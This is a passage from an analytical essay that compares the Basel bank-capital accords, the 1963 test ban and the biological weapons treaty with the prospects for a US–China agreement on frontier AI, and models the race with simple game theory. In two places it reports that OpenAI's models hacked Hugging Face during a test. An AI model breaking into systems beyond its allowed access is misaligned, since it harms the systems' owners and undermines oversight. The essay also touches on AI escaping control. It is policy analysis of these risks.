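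*Resolving the regulator's dilemma* (Kapstein, 1989) describes how states wanted a sound banking system but also competitive banks, and often loosened their rules to give their own banks a cost advantage. Kapstein called this "competitive deregulation".

### Why capital costs money

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners rather than from depositors and other lenders. When loans go bad, the owners lose their money first, so a bank with more capital can absorb larger losses before its depositors, or the taxpayers who insure them, lose money.

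Kapstein imagines two banks with assets of $100 each. Bank A's owners have put in $5 of capital and Bank B's only $2.50. If both sets of owners want a 50 per cent return, Bank A must earn $2.50 and Bank B only $1.25, so Bank B can charge its customers less. But it can survive only half the losses that Bank A can. A regulator who makes Bank B double its capital removes both the extra risk and the price advantage, and Bank B's managers will object if a foreign rival doesn't have to do the same.

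The example overstates the cost somewhat. Shareholders in a safer bank should accept a lower return because they are less likely to lose their money. But bankers believed capital was expensive, and so did the politicians they lobbied.

### From Latin American debt to Basel

In 1982 Mexico announced that it could not service its foreign debt, and other Latin American countries followed. The nine largest American banks had lent Mexico, Argentina and Brazil the equivalent of 140 per cent of their capital, according to Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*. Losing a little over 70 per cent of that money would have wiped out their capital.

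The US government wanted the International Monetary Fund to lend the debtors enough to keep up their payments, which required an American contribution of $8.4 billion. Congress agreed but demanded higher capital requirements for American banks in return. The banks protested that they were already losing business to Japanese banks with much less capital. According to Oatley, Congress therefore tied the higher requirements to an international agreement.

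The obvious place to negotiate a common rule was the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors that had met in Basel, Switzerland, since the 1970s. The committee could not make law, and its members did not agree on what capital was. In 1983 it drew up a list of possible components. Every member accepted shareholders' money and retained profits, but nine countries did not recognise undisclosed reserves and five did not recognise gains from revaluing assets.

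American regulators lost patience and in January 1986 proposed a stricter measure of their own. The country's banks objected again. Chester Feldberg of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York later explained the regulators' view that acting alone could have put domestic banks at "a severe competitive disadvantage" and driven some business abroad (Feldberg (1990), in *The supervisory implications of financial globalization*).

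So the Americans sought an agreement with one country instead of eleven. The Bank of England was also worried about Japanese competition and disliked the common standard that the European Community was developing. Two officials, one from each central bank, began negotiating in the autumn of 1986, and the two countries announced a joint proposal in January 1987.

New York and London were the world's leading financial centres, and no large international bank could risk losing access to both. Japanese bankers saw the proposal as a threat to shut them out. Japanese banks had a lot to lose, since their share of international bank assets had risen from 5 per cent in 1980 to more than a third, and they included seven of the world's ten largest.

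Japan's Ministry of Finance was less hostile than the country's banks, because it had been trying to raise their capital for years. The banks had defeated a proposed law in 1981. In 1986 the ministry issued guidance asking them to hold capital worth 4 per cent of their assets, but it had no power to punish those that didn't. In March 1987 none of the 13 big city banks met the target, and over the next six months eight of them fell further below it.

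The ministry still bargained hard for its banks, mostly over the definition of capital. Japanese banks owned large blocks of shares that they had bought cheaply decades earlier, and they wanted to count 70 per cent of the unrealised gains as capital. American and British negotiators wanted to count none, because share prices could fall. The Japanese side pointed out that the US–UK formula made its banks look far weaker than American ones, although Moody's gave nine of them its top rating. But the rating agencies assumed that the Japanese government would rescue any bank in trouble. In September 1987 the three countries settled on 45 per cent, roughly the portion of the gains a bank would keep after tax if it sold the shares.

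The full committee published a proposal that December and the final accord in July 1988. Banks had to hold capital of at least 8 per cent of their assets, weighted by risk. A $100 business loan counted in full and needed $8 of capital. A $100 mortgage counted at half its value and needed $4, and a loan to the government of a rich country needed none. The committee's chairman later admitted that it had chosen the 8 per cent figure by feel, and it was close to what relatively well-capitalised banks already held.

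### Who gained

Kapstein treats the accord as a solution to a shared dilemma. Banks had become too international for any one country to supervise well, regulators had come to a common understanding of the risks, and two powerful states took the lead. On this view, every country gained safer banks without losing business to the others.

The political scientist David Andrew Singer traces international rules to the pressure legislators put on regulators at home. Legislators leave a regulator alone while banks are stable and profitable, but they demand tighter rules after a crisis and looser ones when foreign rivals are gaining. A regulator who faces both demands at once can't satisfy them by acting alone, and so looks for an international rule. American bank regulators were in that position after 1982. Singer's account also helps explain why securities regulators failed when they tried to agree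 on a common capital rule a few years later. The American securities regulator was under much less pressure and saw no reason to accept a weaker standard.

Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, reject the idea that everyone gained. They argue that American policymakers designed the accord to transfer income from Japanese banks to American ones, compensating the American banks for the stricter rules Congress wanted. In their account, Japan agreed only because the United States used its financial power to make refusal worse than acceptance.

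There is good evidence that the Americans wanted this. In 1987 Gerald Corrigan, president of the New York Fed, told Congress that he placed most emphasis on "moving Japanese bank capital standards into closer alignment with emerging international standards". The fears of Japanese bankers also support Oatley and Nabors's account of how the United States got its way.

The evidence on who paid gives much less support to the view that the accord transferred wealth away from Japan. Wagster (1996), in *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks*, used share prices to estimate that the accord gave shareholders of Japanese banks a gain of 31.63 per cent and had no significant effect on shareholders elsewhere. The accord's effect was hard to separate from everything else in the Tokyo market of the late 1980s, when almost all shares were soaring. But even a much smaller gain would be hard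 to reconcile with a transfer away from Japan.

The economist Edward Kane had predicted something similar at the 1989 conference where Feldberg spoke. The new rule used the value of capital in a bank's accounts, but at market prices the large Japanese banks had up to eight and a half times as much capital as their accounts showed. They could meet the standard fairly easily. Kane thought their real advantages were cheap Japanese savings and protection from foreign competition at home, which the accord did not change.

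The accord left many details to national regulators, who could have used them to favour their own banks. Wagster, Kolari and Cooper (1996), in *Market Reaction to National Discretion in Implementing the Basle Accord*, found that no country's banks systematically gained or lost from this discretion. *The wealth effects of the risk-based capital requirement in banking* (1990) reports that shares in large banks generally fell when the committee announced its plan, and fell most at banks that were short of capital, which is roughly the effect a genuine safety constraint should have.

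The Japanese ministry's behaviour also counts against reading the accord as a pure transfer. The ministry used the foreign pressure to win a domestic fight it had been losing over capital requirements, which it got into Japanese law in 1992. Singer's account best explains why the Americans wanted a common rule, and Oatley and Nabors are right that market power brought Japan into the negotiations. But Kapstein was right that regulators on both sides got something they wanted, though the banks were reluctant.

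The accord did hurt Japanese banks later. The ministry had fought to include share gains in the banks' capital, which left them fragile when Tokyo share prices halved after 1989 and those gains disappeared. In July 1991 the investment bank Salomon Brothers estimated that if the Nikkei share index fell to 18,500, the city banks' capital would average 7.4 per cent, below the minimum. This doesn't support the theory that the Americans had planned the harm, because their negotiators had wanted to exclude those gains altogether.

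### Keeping the ratio and losing the safety

The accord spread much further than required. Quillin, who studied the politics of the negotiations, notes that more than 100 countries had implemented it by the late 1990s, although it had no enforcement mechanism. Regulators wanted to be seen enforcing it because a bank from a country with lax rules looked like a bad risk. But a regulator who mainly wants a good reputation can settle for figures that merely look good.

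Japan's government did this when its banks got into trouble. It changed the accounting rules for the shares they held, which raised their reported capital without adding any money. In 1998 it passed a law that let banks revalue their land. *Revisiting the Level Playing Field* (Allen and Chakraborty, 2007) describes this as a regulatory capital infusion and a divergence from the international requirements. No one could overrule the Japanese government, and foreign governments had little wish to push large Japanese banks into failure.

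Banks everywhere found ways to meet the rule while taking more risk. Oatley compares two business loans, one to a company with the best credit rating and one to a heavily indebted start-up. Both required $8 of capital per $100 lent, but the start-up paid more interest, so the rule made the riskier loan more attractive. Banks could also package their best loans as securities and move them off their books, which left the same capital backing worse loans. The Federal Reserve estimated that securities used in this way came to more than a quarter of total assets at the ten largest American banks.

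Regulators enforced the capital ratio as a limit and also relied heavily on it to judge how safe banks were. Once banks learned to improve the ratio without becoming safer, it became a less reliable measure of their risk. Repairing it took years because every change created winners and losers. German officials delayed publication of the first proposals because they wanted to protect advantages their banks had under the old rules, and Europeans objected to a method they thought favoured American banks. Lall (2014) also found intense fights within the banking industry over Basel II, negotiated from 1999 to 2004, and over its successor.

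Basel II let large banks use their own models to estimate risk, under supervision. The British mortgage lender Northern Rock got permission in June 2007, which lowered its required capital, and it promptly raised its dividend. By September, depositors were queuing to withdraw their savings. The bank ran out of funding rather than capital, and the Basel rules barely covered funding risk.

Most American banks were still using the older rules during the financial crisis of 2007–08, so the crisis was not mainly a failure of Basel II. Since 2002, the older rules had required banks to hold $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary mortgages, but only $1.60 for every $100 of top-rated securities made from mortgages. Banks bought many of these securities and the ratings turned out to be wrong, so a common rule had encouraged banks in many countries to make the same mistake.

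In 2010 the committee agreed on Basel III. It raised the minimum for the best kind of capital, shareholders' equity, from 2 to 4.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets, with a further 2.5 per cent as a buffer. It also added a simpler ratio without risk weights, as a check on the risk-weighted one, and rules on access to cash. In 2017 the members completed the package by limiting how far a bank's own models could reduce its requirements. They were due to apply this last part by 2022, but postponed the deadline to 2023 because of the pandemic.

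### Waiting for Washington

By December 2026 the last part of Basel III was still incomplete in the three largest Western banking centres. In July 2023 American regulators had proposed a version that would have raised capital requirements at large banks by an estimated 16 per cent, and the banks fought it hard. Parajon Skinner (2023) told a House committee that November that Basel standards were only informal recommendations under US law. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies rescinded the proposal and issued three new ones, according to R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported that the Fed was preparing to finalise its rules on December 1.

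| Government | What it delayed or changed | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | In January 2025, moved the start of the package from 2026 to January 2027 | To wait for clarity about American plans, with competitiveness and growth in mind |
| European Union | Applied most of the package in January 2025, but in June 2025 put off the rules on trading risk for a second time, to January 2027 | To keep a level playing field with banks elsewhere, especially in the United States and Britain |
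| United States | Replaced its 2023 proposal in March 2026 | The Fed's head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, says that finishing the rules will give banks more certainty in planning their capital |

Britain and the EU are openly waiting for the United States. EU law let the Commission postpone the trading rules if other countries fell behind. In 2023 the British parliament gave the country's bank supervisor a new objective, secondary to safety, of supporting competitiveness and growth. That is a clearer ranking than American AI regulators have, but a secondary goal can still justify a delay when the danger looks distant.

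Other countries are waiting for the United States, which has the largest financial market and doesn't claim to be waiting for anyone. Its banks also compete at home with lenders that the Basel rules don't cover, and Wiener (2026), in *New Basel endgame rules will make banks competitive in mortgages again*, welcomed the new proposal because it would improve banks' returns on home loans. In 1987 the United States used the size of its market to raise other countries' standards. If it now adopts a weak version, British and European banks will ask for the same, and the competitive deregulation that Kapstein described will return under a common rule.

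The Fed has also changed its stress tests, which are American rules and not part of the Basel agreement. The tests estimate how large banks would fare in a severe recession and help set how much capital they must hold. In September 2026 the Fed's board voted 6–1 to average the results over two years and to ask every year for public comment on its scenarios and models (Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Federal Reserve (2026) said it wanted more transparency and less volatility. Outsiders may well find errors in the models, but banks will also know more about the test before they take it.

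The equity requirements of 2010 remain in force, so banks have not gone back to the conditions of the 1980s, and governments are only delaying an addition to a fairly solid base of rules. Frontier AI has no comparable base, so a government that waits for its rivals before regulating it may leave it with no binding limit in the meantime.

### What made agreement possible

Two central banks wrote the first version of the accord in a few months, after a committee of twelve countries had made slow progress for years. They then needed only Japan to join to cover most of the market. An AI accord might need only two parties, the United States and China, since they have most of the leading developers. But the two central banks were on friendly terms and wanted the same thing, whereas the United States and China are the main rivals in AI and would have no smaller deal to build on.

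Negotiators also had a measure to work with, the capital ratio. They took years to agree on what to count, but banks already kept audited accounts, and a regulator could compare a bank in Osaka with one in Chicago. There is no accepted equivalent for dangerous AI. The nearest is the amount of computing power used in training, which the EU already uses as a threshold. Developers can get more capable models from the same computing power as their methods improve, much as banks took on more risk with the same capital, so any agreed number would need regular revision. The Basel Committee was slow to revise its rules even though its members were allies.

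Finally, the United States and Britain could shut banks that did not comply out of New York and London. The threat worked partly because Japanese banks could keep their access by meeting the standard. Washington's nearest equivalent for AI is its control over advanced chips, but it already denies China the best ones whatever safety rules Beijing adopts. To use chips the way the United States and Britain used market access, it would have to offer China some of them in return for adopting a safety rule, and many in Washington would see that as giving up the race.

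## Nuclear tests and biological weapons: restraint between rivals

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the open air, and in 1972 they agreed to give up biological weapons. The central bankers who wrote the Basel Accord trusted each other, but these two governments were preparing for war with each other, and no higher authority could enforce either treaty. Both countries largely kept the test ban, but the Soviet government was already breaking the biological weapons treaty when it signed.

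### A pause without a treaty

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted 231 atmospheric nuclear tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents with commentary. An American bomb tested in 1954 was nearly twice as powerful as planned, and its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Protests against testing grew around the world.

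President Dwight Eisenhower wanted to stop testing, partly to improve his country's image. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, which made the bombs, wanted to continue in order to stay ahead of the Soviets. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, and that summer experts from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a ban. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Eisenhower then offered to stop for a year from October 31. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all hurried through a last round of tests before the pause began.

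The pause in testing was informal, and at the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he chose not to. Neither side could be sure that the other wasn't testing underground. In April 1961 the head of the CIA told the new president, John F. Kennedy, that detecting a small Soviet test would be a "matter of luck".

The pause ended at the end of August 1961, when the Soviet government announced during a crisis over Berlin that it would resume testing. The reason was not that someone had been caught cheating. The Soviet military had been pressing for tests, and a Soviet diplomat told an American colleague that the United States had tested more weapons and had a more advanced programme. A panel of scientists had just told Kennedy that he had no urgent need to test, but he ordered tests after the third Soviet explosion. He later asked, "What choice did we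 have?" The nuclear powers set off a record 178 bombs in 1962 (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*).

### Twenty inspections or three

Meanwhile the two sides were negotiating a permanent ban, and underground tests were the main obstacle. A small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. The table shows how many inspections a year each side would accept. It draws on Burr and Montford, Time's *Test Ban Chronology* and, for the April 1963 offer, a newspaper report of the time, Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*.

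| Date | American and British position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| 1961 | As few as 12 | None, from November |
| Winter of 1962–63 | 8 to 10, then 7 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | Reportedly 30 over seven years | 2 or 3, with hints of withdrawing the offer |
| July 1963 | Inspections in principle, with no number at first | None |

In early 1963 Kennedy privately authorised his chief negotiator to settle for five inspections, which left the two sides only two or three apart. Burr and Montford doubt that the gap was so small, because the two sides had not agreed on how an inspection would work.

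The American figures rested partly on a mistake. After a series of underground tests in late 1958, an air force office concluded that small earthquakes in the Soviet Union were much more common than the Geneva experts had thought, which meant many more tremors to investigate. Soviet scientists rightly disputed this, and some air force scientists had doubts too, but secrecy kept outsiders from correcting the error, and several years passed before anyone found it.

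Opponents of a ban also argued that the Soviets could muffle a bomb by exploding it in a huge cavern. The physicist Albert Latter worked out the theory, which was sound in principle. But hiding a 10-kiloton explosion would have taken a hole of about a million cubic metres, and several officials doubted that anyone could dig one. Eisenhower and his secretary of state were willing to accept an imperfect monitoring system as long as a cheat ran a real risk of getting caught, while conservative senators wanted a foolproof one.

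The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said that inspectors would be spies. He had some reason to think so, since Eisenhower valued inspections partly as a way of getting "qualified observers" into a closed country. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". So even a Soviet government that never intended to cheat would have had a reason to keep inspectors out.

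### What outsiders could see

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made Kennedy and Khrushchev keener to reach an agreement. In July 1963 Khrushchev proposed a ban on tests in the air, under water and in space, which he had rejected when the Americans and British suggested it. The negotiators finished within two weeks. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections, because each side could detect the other kinds of test from outside its rival's borders. American acoustic sensors had picked up the first Soviet explosion of September 1961 almost as soon as it happened.

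The exception for underground tests also made the treaty acceptable to the American military. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, could have defeated it by testifying against it in the Senate. Kennedy won their support by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. The United States also kept ships, aircraft and staff ready to resume atmospheric testing until 1993, which cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion in total. Senate support also depended on a clause that let a country withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

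Underground testing then increased, according to EBSCO's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty*, and continued for three decades. Kimball and Boese judge that the treaty did not impede American or Soviet weapons development. France and China refused to sign and together carried out more than 70 atmospheric tests by 1980.

The treaty did protect people's health, because the countries that had caused most of the fallout stopped testing in the open air. A government study in 2001 tentatively linked the fallout of the 1950s to more than 11,000 American deaths. Some underground tests still leaked radioactive gas across borders, and *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013), from the National Security Archive, describes a "gentlemen's agreement" that spared both superpowers public criticism over possible breaches.

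Without mushroom clouds, public pressure for a complete test ban weakened. Governments did not finish negotiating one until 1996, and seven years later the United States and China had signed but not ratified it. Senate Republicans blocked it even though instruments could by then detect explosions above one kiloton in any environment with high probability, which suggests that poor detection had never been the only objection.

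### A weapon America could do without

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) quotes the government's reason that such weapons "lacked military usefulness". The government also called them unpredictable. The United States destroyed its stockpile over the next three years and kept only defensive research.

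*Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme just when it had reached fruition after 25 years of effort. The most likely explanation is that a country with thousands of nuclear weapons had little need for biological ones. It could deter a biological attack with its nuclear weapons, so it did not have to know whether the Soviets were giving up their biological weapons. A state can show this kind of restraint without a treaty, inspectors or trust. But Nixon's decision is weak evidence of what a government will do with a technology that it expects to decide the balance of power, as the American and Chinese governments expect of AI.

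The Biological Weapons Convention followed in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. It forbids states to develop, produce or transfer biological weapons. Britain's original draft banned research and included verification, but the Americans and Soviets removed both, according to University of Maryland slides on the history of the Soviet programme (2013). Without verification, each side had to take the other's word, as with the promise on military AI that Bessent described in November 2026.

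### The programme behind the treaty

The Soviet military nearly reached the same judgment as Nixon. In the late 1960s its biological programme was producing little, many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary, and by one insider's account the high command considered closing it. Then Western scientists began to develop genetic engineering. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to rebuild Soviet biology after the state had suppressed genetics for decades. According to Zilinskas, he probably told the leadership that the Americans would use the new methods to make deadlier germs. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that nobody would fund ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The government approved a large new programme sometime between 1969 and 1971, before it signed the convention.

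The KGB told Soviet bioweapons scientists that the Americans were still making biological weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories being turned over to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial. False beliefs about the Americans seem to have led Soviet officials to make more anthrax, according to *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012), a report on a history by Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg.

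The Americans may have encouraged this belief. The slides describe a secret operation that used double agents to mislead Moscow about American biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement, the agents claimed that the United States was hiding a programme. The operation ended in mid-1971. Its effect is uncertain, because no available Politburo document mentions it and Soviet intelligence chiefs probably knew that the real programme had ended. Even without catching a cheat, verification might have helped by giving the Americans a good way to prove that they had kept their word.

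The Soviet programme became the largest in the world. It had five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. The Federation of American Scientists counts only 20 to 30 laboratories and institutes, with 25,000 to 32,000 employees. Many of the sites belonged to Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug company and did enough civilian work to make this believable. At one virus institute, only 30 of the 4,200 staff were cleared to know that the work was for offensive weapons. The stockpiled weapons contained older strains, but by 1990 engineered strains had been tested and were ready.

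In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk. The United States protested six or seven times over the following years, and Soviet diplomats replied that the complaints were harming the convention. Western governments learned the truth about the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the programme was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated.

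Even then, the United States and Britain protested the violation only in private, in May 1990, and asked to settle the matter quietly. They did not want to weaken the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who was negotiating with them on many other issues. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation and ordered an end to the programme. Western teams visited some civilian sites, but the Russian military kept them out of its own institutes by demanding equal access to American ones and drawing out talks about definitions. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia has gone back to denying that the offensive programme existed.

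The best evidence that verification could have helped comes from the Politburo's own discussions. According to the University of Maryland slides, Soviet leaders were discussing a timetable for destroying their biological stockpiles by November 1986, because they expected a separate treaty on chemical weapons to bring foreign inspectors to their sites. The military won repeated extensions, and research on new agents never stopped. Still, the prospect of inspections led the Politburo to discuss destroying the stockpiles, which the convention had apparently not done in 14 years.

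### Value, detection and pressure at home

The convention bound the United States and the Soviet Union equally, and neither could check on the other. The Americans complied and the Soviets did not, so the lack of verification can't explain the difference by itself. How much each government valued the weapons explains more of it, and that value was not fixed. The Soviet military had nearly lost interest until a new technology and an ambitious scientist revived it. A weapons programme would also have been harder to hide in the United States, which has a free press and a Congress that controls spending.

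Detection mattered most in deciding which tests to ban. The two governments prohibited the explosions they could detect from outside and permitted the rest. They kept to the ban for decades, although the American military had wanted to test in every environment. This was easier because both could get much of what they wanted from underground tests, so the treaty is weaker evidence that rivals would keep to a limit that leaves no such alternative. Detection also did little good when nobody was willing to act on it, as the quiet protests of 1990 show.

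Domestic pressure worked both for and against restraint. Fear of fallout gave Eisenhower and Kennedy a reason to stop tests that their own weapons experts wanted, while senators and generals made it harder to agree on inspections and obtained more underground testing as a condition of a treaty. The Soviet public could not campaign against a biological weapons programme it did not know about, so the pressure there came from insiders who wanted the funding.

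### How far this applies to AI

Governments ran their nuclear testing and biological weapons programmes themselves. Kennedy could end American atmospheric tests by ordering his own officials to stop, and the tests had no customers. The Atomic Energy Commission hoped to use nuclear explosives to dig canals, including a new Panama Canal, and even this distant civilian use caused arguments in Washington over whether the treaty should allow it. Private companies develop frontier AI, and most of its use is civilian, so businesses and the public would lose far more from slowing it down than they did from the test ban.

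A government may also not know what its companies are doing, so it could accidentally break a promise it meant to keep. Yeltsin similarly complained that his own military officials would not tell him what was going on. But private employees can change jobs and talk to reporters more easily than Soviet weapons scientists could, so a large programme is harder to keep secret, at least in the United States.

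Biological weapons are a closer parallel to AI than nuclear tests are when it comes to detection. A fermenter can produce vaccines or anthrax, much as a data centre can run an ordinary chatbot or train a dangerous model, and an outsider can't tell which without knowing what is happening inside. Khrushchev feared that inspectors would expose his country's weakness. With AI, the Americans might object to inspections more than the Chinese, because their companies lead the field and have the most valuable secrets to steal.

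The easiest AI agreement to check would cover only the models that companies release. It would have the same gap as the 1963 treaty, because developers could keep building and using more powerful models internally. The public would see fewer alarming products and might stop asking for stricter limits.

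## Proposals for making safety pay in a race between states

The 1963 test ban survived partly because each side could detect violations from outside and gave up little by complying. Most proposals for restraining frontier AI try to create similar conditions. Their supporters disagree about whether this requires changing what governments believe about the danger, what they expect to gain from a lead, or what happens to a government that cheats. A simple game-theory model helps compare the proposals, because each changes a different number in it.

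### Two states, two choices

Suppose two rival states each decide whether to enforce strict safety rules on their AI developers or relax those rules. If only one state relaxes its rules, its chance of leading rises by q and its rival's falls by q. Leading is worth V. If both relax their rules, their chances of leading stay the same. Each state that relaxes its rules also adds a probability p of a disaster that would cause a loss of L for each state, wherever it starts.

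These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose q is 0.2, V is 100, p is 0.01 and L is 1,000. A state that relaxes alone gains 0.2 × 100 = 20 in position and loses 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 in expected harm from disaster, a net gain of 10. Its rival loses 20 in position and 10 from the added danger. If both relax, neither gains position, and each loses 20 from the combined danger.

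| | State B enforces | State B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| **State A enforces** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −30, B: 10 |
| **State A relaxes** | A: 10, B: −30 | A: −20, B: −20 |

State A does better by relaxing enforcement, whatever State B does. If B enforces, A gets 10 instead of 0, and if B relaxes, A loses 20 instead of 30. B faces the same choice, so both relax and lose 20, although each would have got 0 if both had enforced. This prisoner's dilemma arises because a state that relaxes gets all of the gain in position but bears only half of the danger it creates.

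A state will enforce, even against a rival that doesn't, once p exceeds qV/L, which is 20/1,000 = 0.02 with these numbers. A government that put the added risk of disaster at 3 per cent instead of 1 would therefore enforce without any agreement. An expected penalty above 10 for relaxing would have the same effect. A penalty of 15 that a cheat escapes half the time would not be enough, because the expected penalty is only 7.5.

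Now suppose that a state gains only 5 by relaxing alone but still loses 20 by falling behind, as would a government that cares less about winning than about not losing. Relaxing against a rival that enforces now yields 5 − 10 = −5, so enforcing is the best choice if the other side enforces too. If the other side relaxes, a state still loses 30 by enforcing and only 20 by relaxing. Each state should therefore enforce if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do so. Either trust or verification good enough to replace it is enough to keep both sides safe. In the original game, State A would relax even if inspectors proved that B was enforcing, unless B could respond.

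### Enmity, information and fear

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a more general model in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

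Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. If nobody knows anyone's capability, each of n teams chooses a safety level of µ/(en), up to the maximum of 1. Safety therefore falls as enmity (e) or the number of teams rises, and it rises as skill counts for more relative to cutting corners (µ). When µ = 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as moving from the lowest capability to the highest, and their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

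| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capability can make a race more dangerous. In their model, a team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind takes risks to stay ahead. This is a good reason to design inspections and exchanges of test results that don't reveal how close a country is to its next breakthrough. The model doesn't cover inspections that report only on safety, because its teams can't adjust their own precautions to what they learn about a rival's.

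The model also assumes that there is a single race with one winner, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. The incidents of 2026 do not fit this well, since OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had won the race.

The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that states seeking only safety can end up racing, because many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less secure. They arm in response, and the first state takes this as proof of hostility. He compared the mildest version of this problem to Rousseau's stag hunt, in which every hunter prefers to catch a stag together but will chase a rabbit if he expects the others to leave. The modified game above has the same structure.

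Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma most strongly, so a state that can survive being cheated can wait and see. The modified game supports this view. If better cyber defences reduce the harm of falling behind from 20 to 8, a state facing a rival that relaxes loses 18 by enforcing and 20 by relaxing. Enforcing is then its better choice whether the rival enforces or relaxes. Spending on defences can therefore make restraint easier even if it does not slow AI down.

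He also quotes a British army memo of 1903 about building a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo covered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but left out the case where neither did. Bessent nearly made the same omission on September 8, 2026, when he said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026)).

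Greater danger does not always make rivals cooperate. Suppose that, in the original game, two careless AI programmes together created a 4 per cent chance of disaster instead of 2. Each state would lose 40 if both relaxed, so a state that was sure its rival would relax would do better to enforce alone and lose 30. Jervis calls this kind of game Chicken. Each state wants its rival to give way, and so wants the rival to believe that it will never slow down itself.

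### Convincing governments of the danger

The least demanding proposal is to show governments evidence that raises their estimate of p. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wanted American officials to open the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and let the Chinese side ask questions. It quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, as saying that honestly showing China what Americans observe is "a huge way to influence China". It also wanted both countries to define a "genuine security threat" from AI and to publish their research on keeping models under control.

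Supporters say this approach does not require governments to trust each other. A commentary in Townhall (2026) argued that an AI threat from a Chinese company endangers Beijing too, just as one from an American company endangers Washington, and that this shared threat can support a deal between governments that distrust each other.

But the evidence has to be about a state's own models, because in the game each state decides by looking at the danger from its own developers. The Center for American Progress thinks Beijing probably fears a reckless American company more than any Chinese one, and many Americans fear Chinese companies more than their own. A government that considers only its rival's models dangerous has no reason to restrain its own. A briefing on an OpenAI accident would therefore help mainly if Chinese engineers concluded that their models could do the same.

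Evidence that a model is dangerous is often also evidence that it is powerful. A model that can break into thousands of computers looks more dangerous and more worth having. If a demonstration doubles a government's estimate of both p and V, relaxing becomes twice as tempting. And if a government thinks losing the race would be as bad as the disaster, so that V equals L, the threshold for p is simply q. With a q of 0.2, officials would have to be convinced that relaxing adds more than a 20 per cent chance of disaster, and no accident so far comes close to showing that.

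Beijing may also distrust safety proposals because they come from Washington. The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026) cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who says that linking safety to export controls has made China reluctant to discuss either. Before the September talks, China's state broadcaster said the Americans should separate real threats from commercial competition and prove that any rules also bind their own companies. Many observers took these two conditions to be the government's. The Center for American Progress replied that the second was already mostly met, because Washington had restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI while exempting Chinese open-weight models from its framework. This is a good answer, but Chinese officials would find it hard to confirm because Washington has kept the framework secret.

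Publishing safety research lowers p itself instead of raising anyone's estimate of it. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States might benefit even if China published nothing in return, since Chinese models would become less likely to escape control. In the game, halving p cuts each state's loss from a race from 20 to 10, but a lower p also makes relaxing more attractive. If better techniques brought p down from 0.03 to 0.01, two states that had been enforcing would both relax, and each would end up 20 worse off. Publishing still makes sense while governments are racing anyway, as they are now, but it doesn't replace rules.

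### Slowing down on conditions

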